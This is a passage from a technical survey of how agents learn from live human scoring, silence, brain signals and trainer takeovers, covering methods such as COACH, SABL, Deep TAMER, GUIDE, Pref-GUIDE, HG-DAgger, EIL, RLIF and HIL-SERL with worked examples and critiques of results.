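θ ← θ + α f e

Here s and a are the state and action from six steps ago, and λ sets how quickly the record e fades. The fraction is the same as in the basic COACH rule, so a positive score f makes all the actions in the record more likely, in proportion to how much of each remains.

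For scores of +1 and −1, MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so an action's credit halves every 13.5 steps, or about 0.45 seconds. If the trainer takes 0.8 seconds to react, the intended action still gets about 40 per cent as much credit as the most recent action in the record. This setting suits teaching single responses, such as turning away from a nearby ball. The trainer has to give each score promptly, because an action from three seconds ago has almost no credit left.

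For the +4 button, λ was 0.9999, so credit took nearly four minutes to halve. If the trainer presses it after a minute of driving, the feedback applies to about 1,800 actions, and the oldest still gets 83 per cent of full credit. The trainer can therefore reinforce a whole route with one press, as in the lure training. Detours get almost as much praise as useful moves, so the button works best after a run without them. TAMER couldn't reinforce a whole route this way because its credit window on the same robot went back only 0.8 seconds.

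GUIDE doesn't use a trace, because Zhang and colleagues consider a constant delay a reasonable assumption when a trainer scores continuously. They describe the delay as the same in all their studies, but their implementation details list 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for the two maze games. They chose these values after preliminary trials on themselves.

A fixed delay can be wrong for a particular trainer. GUIDE's maze recordings contain about two scored moments per second, so a one-second shift moves each score back by two moments. If a trainer reacts in half a second, the score lands one moment too early. Trainers with quicker reflexes produced better agents in the hide-and-seek game, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these trainers' scores matched the actions more closely. Measuring each trainer's delay before the session could reduce the mismatch, though a trainer's delay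 may also vary during the session.

### What silence can mean

When feedback comes from button presses, most actions may receive none. The trainer may be satisfied, be looking elsewhere or have no opinion. Some trainers also stay silent to show disapproval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the example of dog trainers who reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish. For their dogs, a missing treat means the last action was wrong. If a trainer only punishes, silence instead means the action was right.

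TAMER and COACH ignore silence, which is safe but discards any information it carries. Recording silence as a score of 0 is riskier, because the estimated value of a correct action falls back towards 0 once the trainer stops praising it.

Loftin and colleagues classified 227 online training sessions by whether people gave explicit feedback more than half the time after right actions and after wrong ones:

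| Trainer's habit | Sessions | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to right and wrong actions | 93 | Little |
| Mostly rewards right actions | 125 | The action was wrong |
| Mostly punishes wrong actions | 6 | The action was right |
| Rarely responds | 3 | Little |

In more than half the sessions, silence was a form of criticism, contrary to the common assumption that a quiet trainer is satisfied. Cobot's most dedicated trainers, however, seem to have gone quiet because they were satisfied.

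*DQN-TAMER* (2018) is designed for trainers whose feedback is delayed, irregular and likely to stop. The agent combines a prediction of the trainer's scores with its own estimate of the task's reward. According to Poole and Lee, it gives the predicted scores less weight over time so that it can keep learning after the trainer stops. This requires a task reward. The grid-world tests used simulated feedback.

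### Learning a trainer's habit of silence

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, turned this into a learning rule called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). It describes a trainer with three probabilities: ε is the chance of misjudging an action, μ₊ is the chance of staying silent after an action the trainer considers right, and μ₋ is the same for an action the trainer considers wrong. The chances of silence are then

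P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in five, withholds a reward with probability μ₊ = 0.1 and withholds a punishment with probability μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then follows 26 per cent of right actions and 74 per cent of wrong ones. If an action had an even chance of being right, one silence lowers that chance to 26 per cent, almost as much as an explicit punishment, which would lower it to 20 per cent. When μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

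SABL needs these rates in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, estimates them during training. Explicit feedback soon shows which action is right in some situations. The program checks how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and uses the result to interpret silence in other situations. It then revises its estimate of the whole policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing. In each situation, it chooses the action with the highest value of

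A × (rewards − punishments) + B × silences

A and B are weights that the program calculates from the feedback so far. B is negative if silence tends to follow mistakes and positive if it tends to follow correct actions.

To test the two methods, Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Each action was a separate episode, so the experiment largely avoided the problem of delayed feedback.

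SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53 per cent of sessions. Of two learners that treated feedback as a numerical reward, the one that ignored silence did so in 17 per cent and the one that counted silence as zero did so in 19 per cent. SABL's two silence rates were equal in this study, so it learned nothing from silence either. Its advantage came from treating explicit feedback as evidence about the correct action.

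A further study, with participants from dog-training forums, tested whether learning from silence helped. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50 per cent of sessions, against 23 per cent for SABL. The difference was statistically significant, although only 26 of the 43 participants finished training at least one dog. I-SABL was no faster at getting half or three quarters of the policy right, which makes sense because it needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence.

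The model treats a trainer's silence rates as fixed, which conflicts with the evidence that people praise less as an agent improves. For the reward-giving trainer above, with the rates known exactly, A is about 1.39 and B about −1.05, so four silences outweigh three rewards. If the trainer stops praising a move because the dog has mastered it, the program may classify the move as wrong. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the trainer's habit as silences accumulate, but it still fits a single habit to the whole session.

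### Signals people give without trying

A program could also detect the trainer's reactions without a button press, from facial expressions, posture or tone of voice. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* explores facial expressions as a signal for TAMER agents. Each kind of reaction needs a classifier, a program that labels it as good or bad, and the classifier's mistakes add to the trainer's own.

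Brain activity can provide feedback with more predictable timing. When a person sees an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an *error-related potential*, a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds followed by a positive one after 200 to 500. The response is automatic, although Poole and Lee note that the person still has to pay some attention.

A missing error response is as ambiguous as any other missing feedback. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick the middle object in a row of five. An error response counted as −0.5 or −1, depending on its severity, and no response counted as +1. Under this rule, the arm receives +1 whenever the classifier misses an error or the person's mind wanders.

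Poole and Lee also describe a 2020 experiment by Akinola and colleagues in which brain responses helped a simulated robot learn to navigate. The program first used the responses to learn a model of which actions the person considered correct. A standard reinforcement learning agent then followed this model in some episodes, but less often as training went on. When the classifier was more than 65 per cent accurate at detecting error responses, the agent generally learned faster and performed better than the same algorithm without human input. Below 65 per cent, the results were mixed, and worst near 60 per cent.

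The label-counting formula from policy shaping illustrates why a few percentage points of label accuracy matter. To become at least 90 per cent sure that an action is right, a program needs four more "right" labels than "wrong" ones if each label is 65 per cent accurate, and six more if each is 60 per cent accurate. Because mistaken labels cancel correct ones, reaching those leads takes about 13 labels on average at 65 per cent accuracy and 30 at 60 per cent, if the errors are independent.

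Wang and colleagues later improved the method by asking for feedback only when the agent's choice of action was uncertain and by storing high-confidence labels separately. According to Poole and Lee, this allowed people to help the agent even if the classifier read their brain signals with only 55 to 60 per cent accuracy. The tests covered two simulated robot tasks, and in both the agent could also learn from a simple task reward.

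## How well do people train agents by live scoring?

The first TAMER experiments used Tetris and Mountain Car, where a few numbers describe the situation. An agent that works from a camera or game screen receives tens of thousands of numbers at every step, and a few hundred scores cannot teach it what all those numbers mean. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether people can train such agents by live scoring, and how much the result depends on who gives the scores.

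### Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling

Warnell and colleagues reduced how much the agent had to learn from the trainer's scores. Before the session, they let an agent play Bowling at random and used the images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Each input was a pair of screen images with 51,200 pixel values, and the code had 100 numbers. They then froze the compressing half. During the session, they used the trainer's scores to adjust only a second network, with roughly 2,000 parameters, that predicts a score for each of the game's four actions from the code.

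Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents surpassed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents finished with higher scores than their trainers, and the other three at least matched theirs.

Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learned only from the game's points, found no useful policy in the same 15 minutes. Even with days of training, several such algorithms had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. Deep TAMER also beat the best earlier method for this game, which learned from people's demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues suggest that scoring has the advantage over demonstration when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. Nine trainers also used the original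 TAMER, without success, but this was probably due more to its linear model of the screen images than to the trainers.

The result is impressive for 15 minutes of work, but it comes from one game, and the trainers the agents outperformed were close to beginners.

### GUIDE: 50 trainers and three games

Deep TAMER's trainers scored the agent when they chose to, while GUIDE's trainers rated every decision by hovering the mouse over a scale. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GUIDE, argue that hovering is less distracting than clicking, and that limiting trainers to good, neutral or bad loses the ratings in between.

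After ten minutes, a second network, the trainer's *stand-in*, replaces the person. During the live phase, it learns to predict the person's score from the agent's view and action. The agent adds these predictions to the task's own reward, as it did with the person's scores.

To keep the stand-in from memorising the session, the program sets aside one attempt in five and stops training the stand-in when its predictions for those attempts no longer improve.

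The 50 participants trained agents in three games:

| Game | What the agent decides | The task's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling (modified) | Where to release the ball, when to steer it and in which direction | Pins hit, after each roll |
| Find Treasure | Which point to head for next in a partly hidden maze | +10 for the treasure, −1 per step |
| Hide-and-Seek | Which point to head for next while chasing a scripted opponent | +10 for a catch, −1 per step |

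Zhang and colleagues describe this as the largest sample among related studies, but Li, Hung and Whiteson had already worked with 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, 352 of them children. They reported in *A large-scale study of agents learning from human reward (Extended abstract)* (2015) that adults and children could train TAMER agents to play the video game Infinite Mario.

GUIDE builds on DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, so the main comparison was with DDPG trained on the task's reward alone. The other baselines were SAC, another standard algorithm, and a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. For the two maze games, the researchers also wrote a detailed reward rule by hand, which rewarded the agent for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it.

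### How large was GUIDE's gain?

In Bowling, all methods performed about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. In the two maze games, GUIDE did clearly better than DDPG, and the abstract reports an "up to 30% increase in success rate".

That 30 per cent is probably a gain in percentage points, though Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they mean points or a relative gain. If DDPG succeeded in half its attempts, a gain of 30 points would bring the rate to 80 per cent, while a relative gain of 30 per cent would bring it to 65. In the same sentence, they put GUIDE's lead over the Deep TAMER baseline at 50 per cent. Elsewhere they put that lead at up to 40 points for the average of all 50 trainers. A 40-point lead is possible only if the baseline succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, which would make the relative gain at least 67 per cent. The 50 per cent is too small to be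 the best relative gain, so it is probably in points, and so is the 30. Either way, "up to" means that the 30 is the best case, and the gain in Bowling was small.

The Bowling result differs from Deep TAMER's, where standard algorithms failed at the Atari version of the game. This is probably because the modified version is much easier to learn without help. Its agent makes one decision per roll and immediately receives the number of pins as a reward. In the Atari version, the agent picks a button 20 times a second and has to work out which choices knocked down the pins. Live scores help most when the task's own reward comes late or rarely.

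Part of the gain in the treasure hunt seems to come from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG's, though the two became similar later in training.

GUIDE's lead over the Deep TAMER baseline is harder to interpret. The baseline learned only from the trainer's discrete scores, while GUIDE learned from both continuous scores and the task's reward, so the experiment cannot show how much the hovering interface contributed.

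Zhang and colleagues also report that GUIDE matched the standard algorithms in half the training time. In a 20-minute run, ten minutes of a person's attention saved about ten minutes of computing. This isn't worthwhile for a video game, which a computer can play unattended, but it could be for a physical robot that wears out or breaks things while it learns.

### Differences between trainers

Before training an agent, each participant took six short tests, such as clicking when the screen changed colour, predicting the path of a moving ball and identifying a maze after watching a video of someone moving through it. The 15 people with the best results trained better agents than the group as a whole, and their agents came closer to those trained with the handwritten reward.

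The published correlation coefficient, 7.522, must be an error because correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the strength of this relationship is uncertain. With 50 people and the usual significance test, the reported p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The test results would then account for roughly a fifth of the variation between agents.

The two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes best predicted overall success. Six tests and three games make 18 pairings, and about one of these would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The overall relationship is therefore more reliable than a single pairing, such as the one between quick reflexes and good hide-and-seek agents. People who do well on such tests may also play more video games or concentrate harder, and the study cannot separate these effects from those of the abilities tested.

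### Evidence that scores drift

Ji and Chen used GUIDE's recordings to check whether trainers give similar behaviour similar scores. They split each session into moments, each containing three consecutive images, the agent's actions and the trainer's score. An image-recognition network turned each moment into a list of numbers, and t-SNE arranged the moments on a flat map with similar ones close together. If a trainer scores consistently, neighbouring moments on the map should have similar scores.

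For most trainers they did not, although the pattern was weaker in Bowling. Ji and Chen then took eight moments per game from one trainer's sessions and paired each with its nearest neighbour from at least 100 steps earlier or later. The paired images looked nearly identical, but their scores were very different.

These comparisons would look the same whether the trainer's standard changed, the trainer's attention wandered, or the program assumed the wrong delay and attached a score to the wrong moment.

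A test of Ji and Chen's remedy, Pref-GUIDE, provides better evidence for drift. Pref-GUIDE replaces raw scores with comparisons between moments close together in time. When Ji and Chen also allowed comparisons between distant moments, the agents did worse. If the scores were just noisy around a fixed standard, distant moments should be as easy to compare as nearby ones.

### Turning scores into comparisons

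Pref-GUIDE leaves the live session unchanged and tries to build a better stand-in from its recordings. The conversion works as follows:

1. Take ten scored moments in a row, which cover about five seconds. The method assumes that the trainer's standard stays the same for that long.
2. Pair each moment with every other, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. Mark the moment with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, record a tie.
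4. Move the window along the session and repeat.
5. Train a reward model r so that its predictions match the recorded preferences.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. The predicted probability that the trainer prefers moment A to moment B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If r is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, the probability is about 0.62. Training raises it when the scores favoured A, lowers it when they favoured B and moves it towards 0.5 when they tied.

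Comparing scores only within short windows reduces the effect of drift in the trainer's standards. Suppose a trainer gives +0.6 for exploring and 0 for standing still early in the session. Later the trainer expects more and marks everything 0.8 lower, so exploring gets −0.2 and standing still gets −0.8. If the agent mostly stands still at first and mostly explores later, a model that predicts raw scores will learn about 0 for standing still and −0.2 for exploring, wrongly ranking standing still higher. Within any five-second window, however, exploring scores 0.6 more than standing still, so every comparison favors exploring.

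After the conversion, a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one, provided it is not a tie. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the comparisons don't determine the overall reward level. The designer has to set that level carefully to avoid positive reward cycles.

The number of comparisons also overstates how much the trainer contributed. If the window moves one score at a time, the roughly 1,200 scores from a ten-minute session produce more than 10,000 different pairs, but these pairs contain no more human judgement than the original scores.

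The trainer also never compared two moments directly. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had people rate recorded clips of up to 200 steps, because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour. A live trainer has watched everything that led up to a moment, but Pref-GUIDE's reward model receives only three images and the actions, so it may lack the context that explains the score.

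Another remedy for drift is to help people score consistently. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface for scoring whole attempts by a simulated robot to press a button. It showed four earlier attempts and their scores beside each new one, and users could revise those scores or skip a difficult case. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. Only a handful of people tried the interface, and someone scoring two moments a second would have no time to review earlier scores.

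### Voting across trainers

A reward model built from one person's scores also reproduces that person's lapses, so Ji and Chen tested a second version that combines the 50 trainers' models. Each model predicts a reward for both moments in a pair, A and B. The share of models that predict a higher reward for A becomes the pair's new label, so if 35 of the 50 do, the label is 0.7. A new reward model then learns from these labels.

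Ji and Chen compared the versions by starting from agents that had already been through GUIDE's live phase. That phase lasted ten minutes in the maze games. In Bowling, it lasted five minutes according to Ji and Chen, but ten according to GUIDE's own description. The agents then trained with no person involved for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games.

| Game | One model per trainer | Voting |
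|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better than GUIDE with the 15 trainers who had the best test results | Better than GUIDE, but a single model trained on everyone's pooled data did better still |
| Find Treasure | Better than GUIDE with the top 15, slightly worse with all 50 | Better than GUIDE and than the handwritten reward |
| Hide-and-Seek | Better than GUIDE with the top 15 | Better than GUIDE and than the handwritten reward |

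The treasure hunt shows the limits of the individual models. Comparing nearby scores removes gradual changes in a person's standards, but it can't correct careless scores. Voting among the models can correct for carelessness, as long as different people make different mistakes. Graded labels also worked better than a simple majority vote, which treats a 26-to-24 split among the models as if all 50 had agreed.

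The voting results show that combining many amateurs' scores could improve on the handwritten reward, which was only one expert's attempt at a good rule. Zhang and colleagues had called that reward an upper bound for their method.

The voting method needs far more human time, however. Training one GUIDE agent takes ten minutes of scoring, while the votes for one maze game use sessions from 50 people, which total more than eight hours. Voting also can't start until all the sessions have finished, so this stage is more like offline preference learning than live training.

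The votes also complicate the findings about cognitive tests. The 15 people with the lowest test results made up 30 per cent of the group, and their models cast 29.0 to 30.0 per cent of the winning votes, depending on the game. The top 15's models cast 29.9 to 31.0 per cent. If the low scorers' feedback had been much noisier, their models should have agreed with the majority noticeably less often. The top 15's advantage may therefore come from something the votes do not measure, such as better timing during the live session.

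### When the trainer leaves

A stand-in can provide feedback indefinitely at almost no cost, but its standard is fixed. A person who praised the agent for exploring in minute three could demand more by minute thirty, while the stand-in still scores by what it learned from the first ten minutes, when the agent was poor at the task. As the agent improves, it reaches situations the recordings don't cover, and nobody is there to notice if the predicted scores stop making sense.

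GUIDE offers limited evidence that the stand-in works. Zhang and colleagues inspected its scores for attempts it had not trained on and judged them sensible. The most useful comparison would be with an agent that trains with a person for ten minutes and then continues on the task's reward alone, but neither they nor Ji and Chen included one in their main experiments. Without it, one cannot tell how much of the later improvement came from the stand-in and how much from the initial training with a person.

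Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) address unfamiliar situations in *CueLearner*. Their trainer gives directional cues such as "more to the left" instead of scores, and a model learns to supply the cues in the trainer's place. The program can apply the model's corrections repeatedly, but each one moves the action further from the training data, so errors build up. When adapting an existing policy, they therefore ask the trainer for new cues on the corrected actions and retrain the model. They can also limit how far a correction may move an action. GUIDE does not go back to the trainer to update its stand-in.

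Directional cues also carry more information than scores. In simulated billiards, Schiavi and colleagues needed about a fifth as many cues as scores for the same gain in learning speed, and in a robot navigation task about a tenth. Programs gave the feedback in both comparisons, so the figures don't account for human error or the extra effort of deciding on a direction. The team then tested cues from real people on a navigation policy for a physical robot.

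Stand-ins can also imitate a person's involuntary reactions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used brain recordings from 12 people to build a classifier for each person that detects the brain's response to errors. The classifiers then gave agents feedback during training. With nearly all 12 classifiers, agents learned faster than with the task's rare rewards alone, even when the classifier was only moderately accurate.

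### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

GUIDE collects about two scores a second, on the assumption that more feedback is better. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that who decides when to give feedback also matters. In the experiment, 44 people sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them. They rated with a thumbs up or down whether the robot kept enough distance from people and other robots. One group opened the rating window whenever they liked, and the other received a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt.

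| | Chose when to rate (23 people) | Rated when prompted (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Average share of positive ratings | 78% | 93% |

Prompting people produced more ratings without a detectable increase in mental effort. However, unprompted ratings were a much closer match to people's answers on a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. There was also weak evidence that unprompted ratings reflected how close the robot had come to hitting the person. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that someone who answers a prompt judges the last few seconds, when the robot may have been behaving well, even if it came too close a minute earlier.

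The prompts always arrived just after a completed delivery, which may have made people more generous. The wording may also have discouraged complaints, since the robot stopped automatically one metre away and so always kept a literally "sufficient" distance. The participants worked at the institute that ran the study. The analysis left out four more people who took part but gave no ratings. The robot followed a fixed navigation program and learned nothing from the ratings, so the study measured how informative the feedback was but did not test whether it would have trained a better robot.

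### What short games leave out

In all the games above, a newcomer can recognise good play within minutes. An expert could write the treasure hunt's reward rule in a few lines, which makes the game convenient for research but removes the main reason for having a person score the agent. In tasks where nobody can write such a rule, good performance is often harder to recognise too, so a person's scores may be less reliable than in these games.

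The sessions also lasted only 10 or 15 minutes. That is long enough for a trainer's standards to shift, but too short to show how people score after several hours or whether they have the same expectations the next day. Cobot's trainers, who had months, gave less feedback over time. A mistaken score in a maze wastes a few seconds of play, so these experiments don't show how people score when an error could damage equipment or hurt someone.

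Research on robots has not yet filled these gaps. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 papers from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot. Half were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit the kinds of people who would eventually work with the robots. Only one of the 20 measured whether people felt safe.

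## How does an agent learn when the trainer takes over the controls?

When a physical robot makes a mistake, a trainer can take over the controls, correct it and hand control back. The takeover shows that the agent was going wrong and what it should have done instead. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that the agent can also learn from the period before the takeover, when its behaviour was presumably acceptable because the trainer left it alone.

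Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket and makes ten small movements, or steps, a second. For the first 45 steps it approaches correctly. From step 46 to 60 it drifts left and presses the plug against the casing. The trainer then takes over for 30 steps, lifts the plug, moves it right and pushes it in. Learning methods differ in which of these 90 steps they use and what they infer from them.

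### DAgger and HG-DAgger: copy the corrections

The simplest way to learn from a person's actions is *behavioural cloning*. The policy learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what the person did in each state. The method's weakness is distribution shift. A small error can take the robot to a state the demonstrations don't cover, where it is likely to make a larger error.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"; Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) collects the person's advice in the states that the agent actually reaches. At each step, a weighted coin toss decides whether the machine carries out the person's action or the agent's, and the program records the person's choice either way (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018, *HG-DAgger*). After each round, it retrains the policy on all the data so far. In the socket example, the trainer would have to steer throughout the attempt, even though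 the arm would ignore many of the commands.

People steer badly when some of their commands have no effect. Kelly and colleagues explain that a driver relies on feeling the car respond, so the controls seem to lag and the driver may overcorrect. Their method, HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), therefore lets the trainer decide when to take over and gives the trainer full control until the handover back. It adds only the trainer's steps to the training data. It would keep the last 30 steps of the socket attempt and discard the first 60.

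Kelly and colleagues tested both methods on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They first trained each policy by behavioural cloning on 10,000 of the driver's actions, then ran five rounds that each added about 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the driver's share of control fell from 85 per cent to about 44 per cent.

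Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car among simulated obstacles. The behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The published rates imply that DAgger's test drive was only about a kilometre long, and they say that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers to set a warning threshold, but not to train the policy. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the program records how much their outputs differ whenever the driver takes over. The threshold is the average difference over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

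HG-DAgger's main weakness is that the takeovers contain only recoveries. Spencer and colleagues point out that a policy can copy these perfectly and still be very bad at avoiding the situations that require them. The arm in the example could learn to press the plug against the casing, lift it, move it to the right and insert it, and repeat this detour every time.

### Expert Intervention Learning: use the steps before the takeover too

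Spencer and colleagues designed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) to learn from the whole attempt. The program fits a function that gives every action in every state a cost, and the agent takes the action with the lowest cost. They write this function as Q, like an action value, but it doesn't predict future reward. It only has to separate acceptable actions from bad ones and put the trainer's action first during a takeover. With the threshold set at 0, the socket attempt imposes these constraints:

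- Steps 1 to 45: cost(s, a) ≤ 0, because the trainer did not step in.
- Steps 46 to 60: cost(s, a) > 0, because these steps led to the takeover.
- Steps 61 to 90: cost(s, trainer's action) < cost(s, any other action).

Each update brings the function closer to satisfying the constraints. If the drift to the left at step 50 has a cost of −0.4, which is 0.4 below the threshold, the update raises it. If the trainer's move to the right at step 70 has a cost of 0.3 and pressing down has a cost of 0.1, the update lowers the first cost and raises the second.

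The program can't tell when the drift began, so the designer has to choose how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 for a model car, because its planner looked 15 steps ahead, or about three metres. They then had a person train the car, which was a tenth of full size, to take a sharp right turn:

| Method | Human-driven steps before the car reliably avoided collisions | All steps before that point | Jerkiness of the final steering |
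|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Not reached after 1,680 | Not reached after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| The person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

In simulation, EIL needed the fewest human-driven steps. On the real car, HG-DAgger needed fewer than EIL but ended up weaving, while EIL steered almost as smoothly as the person. The extra information seems to have improved the driving more than the speed of learning, although the evidence comes from one turn and one trainer who took care to be consistent.

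EIL treats the absence of a takeover as approval, so if the trainer looks away while the arm drifts and recovers, the program records the drift as acceptable. Inconsistent standards also limited learning in a later test. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) used a racing game in which a simulated trainer often gave very different ratings to similar-looking states. Both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

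The trainer also has to choose how readily to intervene. In simulated driving, the car learned more slowly when the trainer intervened too readily, because it made fewer mistakes to learn from. When the trainer hardly ever intervened, the car got too little information.

### RLIF: penalise the step before the takeover

EIL and HG-DAgger both copy the trainer's actions, which is a problem if the trainer handles the robot clumsily. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has shown that something went wrong earlier, but copying the emergency braking would not teach an agent to drive well.

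RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to avoid this penalty. No one has to write a task reward. The trainer's steps are also added to the training data, but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

In the socket attempt, step 60 gets the −1. With a discount factor of 0.97, the return from step 50 is −0.97¹⁰, or about −0.74, and from step 20 it is about −0.30. The −1 therefore penalizes the drift most. It also penalizes the early approach somewhat at first, but this effect fades once the agent finds it can follow the same approach without causing a takeover.

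Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers of different skill. One kind of trainer usually took over when a separate value function rated the trainer's action clearly above the agent's. Another took over at random. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand (Pen) and making simulated bodies walk (Walker) or hop (Hopper). A score of 100 matches a reference expert:

| Task and the trainer's own score | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
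|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A trainer who scored about 15 in Hopper could therefore produce an agent that scored 108, provided the takeovers came at the right moments. Timing also mattered in Walker, where the agent's score fell from 103 to 19 when the weaker trainer took over at random. These trainers could be much better at judging than at acting because the simulation used a separate function for each. When Luo and colleagues made the judging function less accurate, RLIF's results got worse.

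Takeovers by real people were also good enough to teach a robot arm two tasks. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after 20 minutes of training. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate. An onlooker can easily see when either task is going wrong.

An agent can learn to avoid takeovers without learning to do the job. If the trainer steps in only when the plug hits the casing, the arm can avoid every penalty by hovering above the socket. The trainer therefore also has to treat a lack of progress as a mistake.

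### HIL-SERL: learn from corrections and a task reward

HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developed, adds a reward for finishing the task. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The operators set up cameras on the robot's wrist and, if necessary, beside it. A pretrained image network turns the pictures into features.
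2. An operator drives the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. These examples train a *success classifier*, a program that recognises from the images when the task is complete. The agent receives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a *demonstration buffer*.
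4. The *actor process* runs the current policy on the robot. For tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller limits the forces so that the robot can safely try out random movements.
5. The trainer watches and can take over at any step with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions.
6. The agent's own steps go into a second store, the *RL buffer*. The trainer's steps go into both buffers.
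7. Meanwhile, the *learner process* draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and periodically sends the new version to the actor.

In the socket example, the first 60 steps go only into the RL buffer, and the trainer's 30 steps go into both buffers. The classifier gives a reward of 1 at step 90.

The equal split gives the trainer's rare steps more weight. If the demonstration buffer contains 2,000 steps and the RL buffer contains 30,000, the learner draws each trainer step about 16 times as often as each of the agent's steps. This helps early in training, when the agent's attempts contain few successes.

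The learner estimates action values by moving each one towards this target:

Q(s, a) → r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the *current policy* would choose in the next state s′. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher values. With a discount factor of 0.97, the reward at step 90 gives the trainer's first move at step 61 a value of about 0.41, if the policy could complete the rest of the movement on its own. Pressing the plug against the casing at step 60 gets a high value only if the agent could recover from there without help.

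But those values are estimates, and too much help can distort them. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because the learner then overestimates values, especially early in training, and training can become unstable. They found that the policy improved faster when the trainer made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

The trainer does less as the policy improves. Early takeovers are long, while later ones fix small errors. In Luo and colleagues' training curves, the intervention rate eventually fell to zero with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger.

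### What HIL-SERL achieved

Luo and colleagues ran each finished policy 100 times without help. For most tasks, they compared it with an HG-DAgger policy that had as many training episodes and roughly as many takeovers:

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per run: imitation | Time per run: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
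| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a shelf's first side panel | 2 | 77% | 100% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Fit its second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 100% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
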